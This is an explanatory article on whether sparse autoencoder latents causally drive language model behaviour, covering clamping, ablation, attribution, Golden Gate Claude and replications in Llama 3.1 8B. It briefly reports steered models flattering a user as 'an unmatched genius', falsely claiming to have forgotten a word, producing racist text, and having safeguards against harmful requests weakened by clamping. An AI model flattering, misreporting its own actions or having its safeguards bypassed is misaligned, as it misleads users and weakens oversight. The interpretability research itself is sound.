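# Do the residual stream latents of sparse autoencoders drive model behaviour?

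## What is a residual stream latent, and what would it mean for one to drive behaviour?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to break a language model's internal state into parts that people can understand. Researchers call these parts latents, or often "features". One autoencoder may have thousands or millions of latents, and many of them each become active on a single recognisable subject, such as a famous bridge or bugs in computer code. Researchers can use latents to read what a model represents and to control what it does. The best-known case of control is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because its makers had fixed one latent at a very high value.

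A latent may change a model's behaviour when researchers set it to an unusually large value, yet have little effect at the values it normally takes. Whether latents drive behaviour therefore depends on which kind of effect we mean.

### The residual stream

A language model takes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and run it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model turns these logits into probabilities for the next token.

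Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and every layer gets its input from it. Apart from a normalisation step, layers read the stream linearly, by measuring how far its vector extends along certain fixed directions. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, so different layers can use different directions. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer removes it, but it can influence only the layers that read from the directions it lies in.

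The individual numbers in the vector have no special meaning. One could rotate the whole space, along with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. So researchers look for meaning in directions. The working assumption behind sparse autoencoders is that a model represents each concept as a direction in the stream, and fits in more concepts than the stream has dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition, and it works as long as only a few of the concepts are present at once.

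### The sparse autoencoder

An autoencoder tries to undo the packing. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Write $x$ for the residual stream vector at one token. The first half of the network, the encoder, computes an activation for each latent $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

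Here $w_i$ is a vector of learned weights, $b_i$ is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from the activations:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$, the latent's decoder direction, is what the latent contributes to the reconstruction when it is active. The encoder weights determine when the latent is active, and training sets them separately from the decoder direction. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, call the encoder "detective" and the decoder "generative".

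The reconstruction is never perfect, and what it misses is the error term, $e = x - \hat{x}$. Training tries to keep the error small while using few latents. Templeton and colleagues minimised, on average over many tokens,

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first part is the reconstruction loss. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the latents' total activation and is weighted by $\lambda$. Other groups use slightly different penalties. Jørgensen and Hansen, for example, work with autoencoders that penalise the number of active latents rather than how strongly they fire. The basic design has hardly changed, though, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same encoder, decoder and pair of losses.

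The largest of the three autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million latents. In each of the three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, leaving up to 35% in the error term.

The autoencoder is separate from the language model, which ordinarily runs without computing any latents. Saying that a latent drives behaviour is therefore shorthand for saying that the part of the residual stream it describes, an amount $f_i(x)$ along the direction $d_i$, affects what the later layers compute.

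### What the training objective leaves out

The loss compares $x$ with $\hat{x}$ and counts up activations. It doesn't include those later layers or the model's predictions. Suppose the stream has a component of size 10 that no later layer reads. Leaving it out of the reconstruction adds 100 to the squared error, so training will use latents to represent it. Leaving out a component of size 0.1 adds only 0.01, even if that component determines the next word.

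In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found an example of the first kind of mistake in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with a 768-dimensional stream. They tested whether the model used the direction along which the activations before layer 10 vary most. At each position after the first, they replaced the amount of that direction with an amount from some other text. The model's predictions barely changed, with a KL divergence (a measure of the gap between two probability distributions) of 0.01. This was the smallest effect among the 30 directions of greatest variation. Yet a standard autoencoder reproduced the direction faithfully, and 593 of its latents formed a cluster pointing partly away from it. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) argue that standard training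 is biased towards the opposite mistake, neglecting features that have small activations but a strong influence on the output.

Braun and colleagues also trained autoencoders by feeding the reconstruction through the rest of the model and penalising any change in its predictions. Such an autoencoder needed about 28 active latents per token to preserve the model's performance as well as a standard one did with 69. The comparison is not quite clean, because these reconstructions produced rather different activations in the later layers. With an extra penalty for those differences, the autoencoder still needed only 37. So a standard autoencoder seems to use a good part of its capacity for structure that has little effect on the model's predictions.

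Standard latents can still be useful. A perfect reconstruction would preserve everything the model does, and a fairly good one preserves much of it. But reconstruction quality depends on all the latents together, so researchers can't infer from it whether any particular latent drives behaviour. To find out, they have to intervene on latents individually and observe how the model's behaviour changes.

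### Clamping, ablation and attribution

Steering is the general name for changing a model's activations while it runs, in order to push its output toward or away from some concept. With latents the usual method is clamping. The experimenter runs the encoder, replaces the activation of latent $i$ with a chosen value $c$, runs the decoder, adds the error term back, and hands the result to the next layer. All the other latents cancel out, which leaves

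$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

The intervention moves the stream only along the latent's decoder direction. If the latent was inactive, clamping it to $c$ adds $c$ times that direction to the stream. Templeton and colleagues did this at every token position and expressed $c$ as a multiple of the latent's highest observed activation.

Ablation sets $c = 0$. This removes the latent's contribution, so it can only have an effect where the latent was active. Templeton and colleagues ablated latents at one token position at a time. This is slow with hundreds of latents active on a token, because each active latent at each position needs a separate run of the model.

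Attribution is the cheap substitute. Choose some output quantity $m$, for instance the logit of "sad" minus the logit of "happy". Its gradient $\nabla_x m$ gives the rate at which $m$ changes as the stream moves in each direction. Ablating latent $i$ moves the stream by $-f_i(x)\,d_i$, so to a first approximation $m$ falls by

$$a_i = f_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot \nabla_x m)$$

which is gradient times decoder direction times activation. A single gradient calculation then yields an estimate for every latent. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) relies on linear approximations of this kind to find the latents most implicated in a behaviour. They are estimates, and they go wrong where the later layers respond in a strongly nonlinear way. On two prompts where Templeton and colleagues computed both, attribution correlated with the true ablation effect at about 0.81. The correlation between ablation effect and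 plain activation was 0.12. How strongly a latent fires was, at least on those prompts, a poor guide to how much it mattered.

Some studies leave out the error term and pass on only the reconstruction, which disturbs the model even before any latent is changed. With Braun and colleagues' standard autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2 small, this raised the model's prediction loss by 0.145, from a baseline of 3.139. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) cites earlier work in which reconstructions hurt the model's loss more than random changes did. In the same paper, a linear function of the original activation predicted about half of the error vector, which is good reason not to treat the error as mere noise. A study that omits the error term should compare the clamped model with the model running on the unmodified reconstruction, because a comparison with the original model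 mixes the effect of clamping with the effect of dropping the error.

### A worked example

Take a residual stream with just three dimensions and an autoencoder with two latents. At some token the stream holds $x = (2, 1, 0)$. The decoder directions are $d_1 = (1,0,0)$ and $d_2 = (0,1,0)$, the activations are 1.5 and 1, and the decoder constant is zero. The reconstruction is $(1.5, 1, 0)$ and the error term is $(0.5, 0, 0)$. (A shortfall of this sort is common in practice, because the sparsity penalty pushes every activation down a little.)

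Now clamp the second latent to 10. The formula gives

$$x' = (2,1,0) + (10 - 1)\,(0,1,0) = (2, 10, 0)$$

After the second latent is clamped to 10, a later layer that reads along $(0,1,0)$ gets 10 instead of 1, while a layer that reads along $(0,0,1)$ still gets 0. If the output depended only on the layer that reads along $(0,0,1)$, clamping the latent to 10 or even 10,000 would not change it. Ablating the latent instead gives $(2,0,0)$, so the layer that reads along $(0,1,0)$ drops from 1 to 0 and the layer that reads along $(0,0,1)$ still gets 0.

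Without the error term, the clamped vector would have been $(1.5, 10, 0)$. A layer reading along $(1,0,0)$ would then get 1.5 instead of 2, and an experimenter could easily attribute the result to the second latent.

### Three causal questions

"Does this latent drive behaviour?" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A latent might drive behaviour in the sense that the model needs it in an ordinary run. The test for this is to ablate the latent on text where it fires on its own. It might also drive behaviour in the sense that forcing it on is enough to produce a behaviour. The test for that is to clamp it high, usually on text where it would otherwise be inactive. The two tests can disagree, as the worked example shows. Suppose a later unit reads along $(0,1,0)$ but responds only to the amount above 5. It outputs 0 both in the ordinary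 run and after ablation, so the latent has no effect on it there, but clamping the latent to 10 raises its output to 5. Suppose instead that the unit's output rises with the reading up to 1 and then stops. Ablation then lowers the output from 1 to 0, while clamping to 10 leaves it at 1.

Steering experiments mostly set latents to extreme values. Templeton and colleagues found that they typically had to clamp a latent outside the range it reached on its own to get interesting results, and they usually used values up to ten times its maximum, positive or negative. When they clamped a latent for hatred and slurs to twenty times its maximum, the model produced racist text. They noted that this does not mean the model would do so when running normally.

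Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, built a toy network in which ablation and steering disagree completely. The network sometimes stores two concepts as opposite directions along one line. A latent on that line can match either concept up to a minus sign, but the encoder lets only positive values through, so the latent fires for one concept and never for the other. When the other concept is present, the latent is already at zero, so ablating it has no effect. Steering along its decoder direction with the right sign still changes that concept's output quite specifically. This very small artificial model is little evidence of how common such cases are in real models, but it shows that ablation and steering can't be treated as measures of the same quantity.

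A latent's effect may not match its label. Researchers usually label a latent by looking at the snippets of text that activate it most strongly, as Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent could in principle respond consistently to something "and then have no function". It could also have a function that its label doesn't suggest. Braun and colleagues found a latent in GPT-2 small that fires on full stops in baking recipes and appears to raise the probability of words that open the next sentence, such as "Then" and "Afterwards". Someone who saw only the activating text would label it "full stops in recipes" and might expect that turning it up would produce more text about baking. Researchers can often catch such a mismatch with the logit lens, which projects a latent's decoder direction directly onto the vocabulary to show which tokens it favours,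 but this covers only the latent's direct effect and not its effects through later layers.

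## What did Golden Gate Claude and the other clamping demonstrations show?

Researchers label a latent by reading the text that activates it, so the label starts out as a guess about what the latent detects. In a May 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues tested whether these labels also predicted how latents affected the model's output. They clamped single latents to very high or very low values and read what the model wrote. In the cases they published, the model did what the label suggested, and Anthropic turned one case into a public chatbot, Golden Gate Claude. These cases are good evidence that forcing a latent on can be enough to produce a behaviour, but they give little indication of how often this works. Attempts to repeat them in an open model have been less successful.

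### The experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet

The researchers trained three autoencoders on the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. They chose that layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there. The larger autoencoders had many dead latents, which never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 65% of the largest autoencoder's latents were dead, leaving about 12 million in use.

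The researchers steered the finished commercial version of the language model, using prompts in the usual format of a conversation between a human and an assistant. The autoencoders' training text contained no conversations in that format. The researchers clamped one latent at a time and left the error term in place. All the multiples below are of the clamped latent's highest activation on the training data.

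The Golden Gate Bridge latent comes from the largest autoencoder and fires on mentions of the bridge in many languages and on pictures of it. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to 10 times its maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Another latent fires on transit infrastructure, including trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes. Clamping it to 5 times its maximum had a subtler effect. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) quotes the exchange, in which the model was asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street and its answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

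The code error latent fires on misspelled variable names in Python, C or Scheme, on division by zero, and on many other programming errors, but not on spelling mistakes in ordinary English. The researchers gave the model a correct Python function for adding two numbers, followed by a call to add 1 and 2. With the latent set to 3 times its maximum, the model invented an error message instead of giving the result. The message reported a type error, as if Python could not add two integers.

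Templeton and colleagues then tried the reverse by misspelling a variable inside the function, which makes the program crash, and clamping the latent to −5 times its maximum. The model gave the answer 3, as though the spelling were right. When they also added an extra Python input marker to the end of the prompt, the model rewrote the whole function with the bug corrected. They call this last result "somewhat delicate" because it depends on the details of the prompt.

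Another latent fires on the names of functions that perform addition, including a function that only calls another function that adds. The researchers showed the model a function that multiplies its two inputs and asked what it would output for 1 and 2. Normally the model worked through the code and answered 2. With the addition latent clamped to 5 times its maximum activation, it answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

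One latent fires on sycophantic praise. It was tested with a prompt in which a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". The model normally replied that the idiom dates back to at least the 1800s. With the latent clamped to 5 times its maximum activation, the model called the saying brilliant and the user "an unmatched genius".

A few latents needed smaller multiples. One of them fires on dialogue and the notion of an assistant. When the researchers clamped it to −2 times its maximum, the model answered "Who are you?" by describing itself as a person who was there to help, instead of an AI made by Anthropic. In another test, a user asked the model to forget a word, which a transformer can't do on request. The model normally claimed to have complied. Clamping a latent for internal conflict to twice its maximum just before the final reply made the model reveal the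 word and explain that it could not really forget anything. Clamping a latent for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. Several other demonstrations weakened the model's safeguards against harmful requests.

### The public demo

The week the paper came out, Anthropic put a version of the model with the bridge latent turned up on its website for 24 hours. Most of its replies mentioned the bridge, whatever the question. When a user asked how to spend $10, it recommended paying the toll to drive across the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. When users asked what it imagined it looked like, it usually said the bridge.

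Anthropic stressed that the model was not play-acting. The company had changed only the activations, without adding a hidden instruction to the prompt or retraining the model on new data. It called the change "precise" and "surgical". Those words fit the intervention, which moves the residual stream along a single direction, but they describe the result poorly, since a user who asked for advice about money got an answer about the Golden Gate Bridge.

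The replies related the bridge to the prompt rather than just repeating its name. One mentioned the toll in answer to a question about spending $10, and another included fog in a love story set in San Francisco. The later layers seem to have combined the forced concept with the rest of the prompt and with the model's knowledge of the bridge. Anthropic's announcement gives no figures for how many replies mentioned the bridge or how many were still useful, so the demo adds examples to the paper but no measurements.

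### Why these cases count as evidence

Templeton and colleagues labelled each latent using only text that activated it, then intervened on it mostly in text that didn't. They did not use the model's output to choose the labels, so the labels could easily have failed to predict what the interventions would do.

The clamping demonstrations could have failed, because the autoencoder's training loss does not depend on the model's predictions. A latent that detected the Golden Gate Bridge perfectly might still, when turned up, have made the model write about cookery or produce noise. The model could have turned to any of thousands of subjects, but it wrote about the one named in the latent's label. Latents for flattery, errors in code and addition also had the effects their labels suggested. The researchers chose which cases to publish, so a great many failures could have gone unreported, but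 that selection could hardly have produced successes this specific.

The programming cases also suggest that clamping a latent does more than make words on its subject more likely, a possibility the bridge case leaves open. Making words about addition more likely would not obviously lead the model to answer 3 for a function that multiplies 1 and 2. The later layers appear to have used the forced direction as information about what the function does, and the model's explanation fits its answer. Ordinary runs provide some support, since the addition latent ranks among the top ten by attribution when the model works through code that adds. Still, the clamping result covers only one function with one pair of inputs.

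The argument from silent latents doesn't cover interventions where the latent was already active. For example, the researchers chose the internal conflict latent because it was active just before the model's reply. The code error latent was also active on the misspelled variable when they clamped it to −5 times its maximum. This clamp goes well beyond ablation, because an ordinary activation can't fall below zero, and a clamp at −5 adds a large amount of the opposite direction, which the latent never does by itself. The model failed to detect the bug with this clamp, but it might still have detected it with the latent at zero.

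### Chosen cases and large values

Templeton and colleagues chose the bridge and transit latents because they were straightforward to interpret, and say these latents are not representative. They report no systematic success rate for steering, so a reader can't tell whether they tried 30 latents or 3,000, or how many failures they left out. They also didn't set the steering strength in advance, because the strength needed to get interesting behaviour varied between latents. Trying many strengths and reporting the one that worked gives better-looking results than choosing one beforehand. However, they aimed to show that latents could have the expected effects, not to build a reliable method of control.

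Clamping a latent to around 100 times its maximum, positive or negative, typically made the model produce nonsense, such as repeating one token forever. So the values that worked were usually above anything the latent reached naturally but below the point where the model broke down.

Templeton and colleagues suspect that a latent needs to go beyond its natural range because clamping raises it without the other latents that are normally active alongside it. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", for instance, the most active latent was the one for the bridge itself. The next four were for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks.

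Suppose each of these five latents contributes 1 unit to a direction that a later layer reads. A real mention of the bridge then supplies 5 units. Clamping the first latent to its maximum supplies only 1, so the experimenter has to clamp it to 5 times its maximum to match a real mention. If this explanation is right, the large multiples are less artificial than they look, because they replace contributions that the other latents would normally make. Otherwise, the experiments mostly show what happens in states that the model never enters. The paper reports no test of clamping the whole group together at ordinary values.

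The latents' names may also fail to describe most of their activations. The researchers had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well each label fitted about 1,000 of its latent's activations, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations nearly always matched, but weak ones, which are far more common, matched less well. An outside critic pointed out that, by the paper's own ratings, the text is irrelevant to the bridge at the median token where the Golden Gate latent is active. The critic argued that naming the latent after its strongest examples therefore misrepresents what it usually responds to.

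Templeton and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that the largest activations affect the model most and that very weak ones probably mean little. They had also found that rounding small activations down to zero could make latents more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. This is a reasonable defence of the label as a description of the latent's strong activations, but it doesn't explain what the latent does on most of the tokens where it fires. The clamping experiments can't explain that either, because a latent at 10 times its maximum is far above its typical weak activations.

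### The comparison with few-shot steering vectors

Researchers could already steer models without autoencoders. A simple method is to run the model on texts with and without a concept, average the residual stream vectors in each group, and subtract the "without" average from the "with" average. Adding a multiple of the difference to the residual stream then pushes the model toward the concept. If this worked as well as clamping latents, an autoencoder would add little to steering, despite the compute needed to train it.

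Templeton and colleagues compared latent steering with steering vectors in seven cases. In all seven, latent steering had already succeeded, and one or two example texts had been enough to find the latent quickly. They built each steering vector from the same examples, using the residual stream at the last token of each, and adjusted its strength by hand until they were satisfied that they weren't missing anything. In two cases, gender bias and agreement, the vector steered about as well as the latent. In the other five, which included secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, only the latent worked.

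The design of the comparison favours latents, because every case began with a latent that worked. Vectors could at best match the latents, and the test could not reveal concepts that only a vector could steer. The vectors were also built from only one or two examples. The difference between two texts includes everything that differs between them, including length, tone and wording, and these irrelevant differences only average out over many pairs. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that other methods may do as well or better with more examples. They think the main advantage of latents is that researchers can find useful directions they would not have thought to look for. For example, few people would have guessed that turning up the internal conflict latent would produce an honest answer about forgetting.

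### Repeating the experiment in an open model

Claude 3 Sonnet's weights are private, so outsiders could not rerun the demonstration. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, tried to reproduce it in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much smaller chat model from Meta with public weights and 32 layers. Public autoencoders existed for seven of those layers, and the one for layer 15 had one clear latent for the Eiffel Tower. All its strongest activations came from text about the tower, and the highest was 4.77.

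According to the logit lens, the tokens that this latent's decoder direction most strongly promotes include "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage", and none of the top ten has any obvious link to Paris. The latent presumably makes the model mention the tower through its effect on later layers.

Louapre first added the latent's decoder direction to the residual stream at strengths from 0 to 14, with 50 prompts at each strength. Another language model graded every answer from 0 to 2 for mentioning the tower, for following the instruction and for fluency. Almost nothing changed below a strength of 5. Between 5 and 10, answers began to mention the tower, but fluency and instruction-following dropped abruptly. At higher strengths, mentions of the tower declined too, and the model ended up repeating the letter E. The best strength was 8.5, or 1.8 times the latent's natural maximum.

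The right strength also depended on the prompt. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, but its answer to a request for business ideas showed no clear sign of the tower. At 11, it clearly mentioned the tower when asked for business ideas, but answered "Who are you?" with gibberish.

Louapre then tested the best setting on 400 new prompts. For comparison, the ordinary model got a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) to mention the Eiffel Tower in every response. The steered model averaged 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. The prompted model scored higher on all three, including 1.55 for fluency.

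Louapre also combined the three grades for each answer with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any grade is zero. On this measure the steered model averaged 0.44 and the prompted model 1.67, out of a possible 2. An answer with no zeros gets at least 1, so an average of 0.44 means that at least 56% of the steered answers got a zero on at least one grade. The separate averages for each grade don't show this, because an answer that reads well but ignores the tower can offset one that dwells on the tower but is unreadable.

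Clamping the latent at 8.5 produced more mentions of the tower than adding the same amount, without worsening the other two scores. AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, found the opposite in Google's Gemma models. Making sampling less random and penalising repeated tokens made the answers more fluent.

Louapre steered several latents in different layers at once, but did not test a single latent in each layer in turn. The seven layers contained 19 candidate latents for the Eiffel Tower. Louapre used an automatic search to find good steering strengths, first for two latents in layers 15 and 19 and then for eight in layers 11 to 23. Both combinations were only marginally better than one latent, with slightly better fluency and instruction-following but slightly fewer mentions of the tower.

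This result is mild evidence against the idea that single latents need large values because related latents are off. If that were the only reason, turning on several related latents should have helped more. But the test is weak, because the latents came mostly from different layers, so some may have been later copies of the same signal, and the scores were so noisy that the search may have missed the best combination.

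It is also unclear why Claude stayed coherent at multiples that would have made Llama produce gibberish. Clamping Llama's Eiffel Tower latent at five to ten times its maximum, as was done in Claude, would have meant strengths of about 25 to 50, and almost anything above 20 produced gibberish. Louapre leaves the question open. Part of the answer may be that the multiples aren't comparable. The best strength in Llama was about half the typical length of the stream vector at that layer, so the latent's natural maximum was more than a quarter of that length. If a latent in Claude reached only 5% of the stream's length at its maximum, then 10 times the maximum would also be half the stream's length. This is hard to check because Anthropic kept the model's size out of the paper and left the units off some plots.

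Ronge and colleagues ran a second replication in Llama 3.1 8B, with autoencoders for all 32 layers, each with about 32,000 latents. They chose a layer 18 latent that fires on coffee and related words in English, German and Japanese. The unsteered model continued "My favorite drink is" with cocktails, but turning the latent up made it write about coffee. For a sentence about a breakfast item grown mainly in Brazil, the model normally supplied "100% Arabica coffee", but with the latent turned down it supplied a generic health product. Steering worked best in the middle layers, and it tended to make the output chaotic in early layers and have little effect in late ones. These layer comparisons are impressions from examples, because the researchers lacked the resources to measure the effect of layer systematically.

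Their procedure also differs slightly from Anthropic's. As they describe it, they multiplied the latent's contribution by a coefficient and added the result to the original contribution. A coefficient of 2 would then triple the latent's activation, but would have no effect where the latent was inactive. The coffee latent fires on the marker that opens every input about as strongly as it does on coffee-related text, so it was active at least at that position even in a prompt about cocktails. The coffee result is therefore a less clean test of the label than the bridge result.

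Other latents had misleading labels. One in layer 29 was automatically labelled "references to coffee" but fired on the letters "coff". When Ronge and colleagues turned it down and gave the model a sentence about lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The effect of steering matched what the latent fired on rather than its label.

The effects of a tennis latent in layer 16 are harder to explain. The unsteered model gave baseball as its favourite sport. With a coefficient of 1, it switched to soccer and also mentioned basketball, but not tennis. It wrote about tennis and its famous players only when the coefficient was 2, and moved on to other sports in the next paragraph. Templeton and colleagues had warned that a latent's effects could differ in this way from the text that activates it, but reported seeing no evidence of this in Claude.

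## How much do latents matter when the model runs normally?

Golden Gate Claude shows that a latent can change a model's output when researchers force it far above its usual range, but not whether the same latent affects the output in an ordinary conversation about San Francisco. To find out, researchers ablate the latent, setting it to zero on text that normally activates it. If the output stays the same, the latent wasn't necessary for that output.

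Most latents are zero on most tokens, so ablating a latent by setting it to zero disturbs the model much less than clamping it to ten times its maximum. The effects are usually smaller too, and researchers have to decide what counts as an effect. They might look for a change in one token's logit, a shift in the probabilities of all possible next tokens, or a different final answer. Ablating a latent can easily change a token's logit without changing the final answer.

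### The Kobe Bryant prompt

Templeton and colleagues ablated latents in Claude 3 Sonnet on the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". To answer, the model has to connect Bryant with the Los Angeles Lakers, Los Angeles with California, and California with Sacramento. The researchers measured the logit of "Sacramento" minus the logit of "Albany", the wrong capital to which the model gave the highest probability. They ablated each active latent from the smallest of their three autoencoders, one token position at a time, and ranked the latents by their effect on this difference.

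The five latents with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. So the middle layer seems to have contained the intermediate steps, and the later layers seem to have used them. But all five latents are from the same layer, so ablating them can't show the order of the steps, such as whether the model got to California through the Lakers or directly from Bryant's name.

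How strongly a latent fired was a poor guide to its importance. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest ablation effects. Of the important latents, the Lakers latent ranked 70th by activation, the California latent 97th, and a latent for Los Angeles area codes 162nd. Attribution, the gradient-based estimate, was a much better guide. Eight of its top ten latents were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, in line with its correlation of about 0.8 with those effects.

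Templeton and colleagues tested whether the California latent ranked highly only because California is associated with Kobe Bryant. They changed the question to ask for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, where the expected answer begins with "Boston". The Bryant and Lakers latents again had the largest effects, followed by latents for sports rivalries, enemies and competitors, while the California and Los Angeles latents now had little effect. The ablations therefore identified latents the model needed for each question, not just any latents connected with Bryant.

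A simpler prompt gave a similar result. It quoted John as wanting to be alone and asked how he felt, with "sad" and "happy" as the two completions. The largest effects came from a latent for wanting time to oneself and a latent for sadness. The first of these was also the most active latent, excluding those that fired on the start-of-text marker, but the next two most active fired on "be" in phrases like "want to be" and on the word "alone".

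Templeton and colleagues describe the Bryant example as "somewhat cherry-picked", and the result depends partly on the choice of Albany as the baseline. A latent that raises the logit of every capital by 2 doesn't change the difference between the Sacramento and Albany logits, so the comparison filters out whatever makes the model name a city. With other baselines, the top latents were sometimes about trivia questions or places in general. For some other prompts, the top latents mainly described the input text or the coming output, with no interesting steps in between. The researchers suspect that the model did most of the computation for those prompts before or after the middle layer.

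Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, later tested more widely whether latents' activations predict the effects of ablating them. They ablated latents in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. They predicted how each ablation would change the probability of the answer, using either the gradient or a linear regression of that probability on the latent's activation across many prompts. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97% of cases, and the regression in only 17 to 35%.

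The regression did worse than chance partly because of how it was set up. It used only the latent's activation at the last token of the prompt, so it predicted zero for any latent that never fired there. Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. But a latent that fires mid-prompt can still affect the answer, as the Lakers latent presumably did, and a method that uses only the last position will miss that effect.

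One of Guo and colleagues' examples also shows that an active latent can work against the model's answer. Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method based on how activations varied with the answer ranked 39 latents. Removing the top-ranked latent hardly changed the probability, but removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the residual stream only a quarter as much. They picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show that the effect is typical.

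### How widely an effect spreads

Removing a latent changes many logits at once, and an early way of studying ablation effects was to measure how widely they spread. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed latents one at a time from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They recorded the change in every token's logit at 16 positions, starting from the position of the ablation. At each position they subtracted the median change, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. They then put all the remaining changes into one long vector $\delta$ and calculated

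$$\left(\frac{L_1}{L_2}\right)^2 = \frac{\left(\sum_j |\delta_j|\right)^2}{\sum_j \delta_j^2}$$

Here $L_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes, and $L_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The result is an effective number of affected logits. If an ablation changes $n$ logits by the same amount $a$ and leaves the others unchanged, the formula gives $(na)^2/(na^2) = n$. Gao and colleagues divided this effective number by the number of entries in the vector to get a fraction between 0 and 1, with lower values for sparser effects.

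Latents scored 10 to 14%. The researchers also ablated single channels of the residual stream (the individual numbers in its vector), and these scored about 60%, close to the $2/\pi$, or 64%, expected from a vector of random numbers. Removing a latent therefore has a much more selective effect than removing an arbitrary channel, which is some evidence that latents correspond to units the model really uses. But the effect is sparse only by comparison, since 10 to 14% of GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens is 5,000 to 7,000 tokens at each position.

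The measure also doesn't depend on the size of the effect. With a vocabulary of four tokens and a single position, the changes $(3, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(0.003, 0, 0, 0)$ both score 25%, although the second ablation has almost no effect on the output. A low score can therefore come from a latent with a strong, precise effect or from one that hardly matters, and we need other measurements to tell which.

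### Removing latents for single tokens

Some latents fire on just one word and its variants, such as "Manhattan" and "MANHATTAN". They are convenient for ablation studies because their labels are hard to dispute and the obvious output to check is the logit of that word. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for such latents among 3.9 million from six language models. The autoencoders came from three families, each with its own training recipe.

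For the ablations, the researchers selected latents whose decoder direction pointed clearly towards the model's internal vector for one token. They subtracted each latent's contribution wherever it was active, leaving the error term in place, and recorded the average change in that token's logit. As a control, they removed other latents with similar activation strengths. They ran this comparison on 208 combinations of layer and autoencoder family. In 178 of them, removing the selected latents lowered the token's logit significantly more than removing the controls. Most of the other 30 came from one small model, Gemma 3 1B.

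The figure of 178 out of 208 shows that the effect is consistent but not that it is large. Cho and colleagues also sorted 26,594 single-token latents by the kind of token they represent. The five main groups, which make up 69% of these latents, had quite different effects.

| Kind of token | Share of all latents sorted | Average change in the token's logit | Latents that changed the logit by more than 0.1 |
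|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and digits | 0.7% | −0.522 | 58% |
| Function words | 4.6% | −0.220 | 38% |
| Proper nouns | 8.4% | −0.070 | 13% |
| Content nouns | 52.0% | −0.063 | 13% |
| Abbreviations | 3.6% | −0.033 | 9% |

Lowering a token's logit by 0.1 while the others stay the same reduces its probability from, say, 10% to about 9.1%. Only about 15% of latents across the five groups had a larger effect, so most of these latents have a weak effect on the token they represent.

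This test may understate how much the latents matter, because the researchers measured the logit at the position where the latent fires, and the model's output there predicts the next token. If a latent fires when the model reads "Manhattan", the logit of "Manhattan" at that position reflects how strongly the model predicts that the word will appear twice in a row, which is rare. The latent might have a much larger effect on the logit of a word like "Project", or on the answer to a question about New York a paragraph later, but the test wouldn't measure either effect.

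Removing a latent lowered the token's own logit more in later layers. With one set of autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, the average drop was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. With another set for the same model, the averages were 0.006 and 0.182. Few layers come after a late latent, so what it adds to the residual stream affects the logits almost directly, while an early latent affects the output mostly through later layers' computations.

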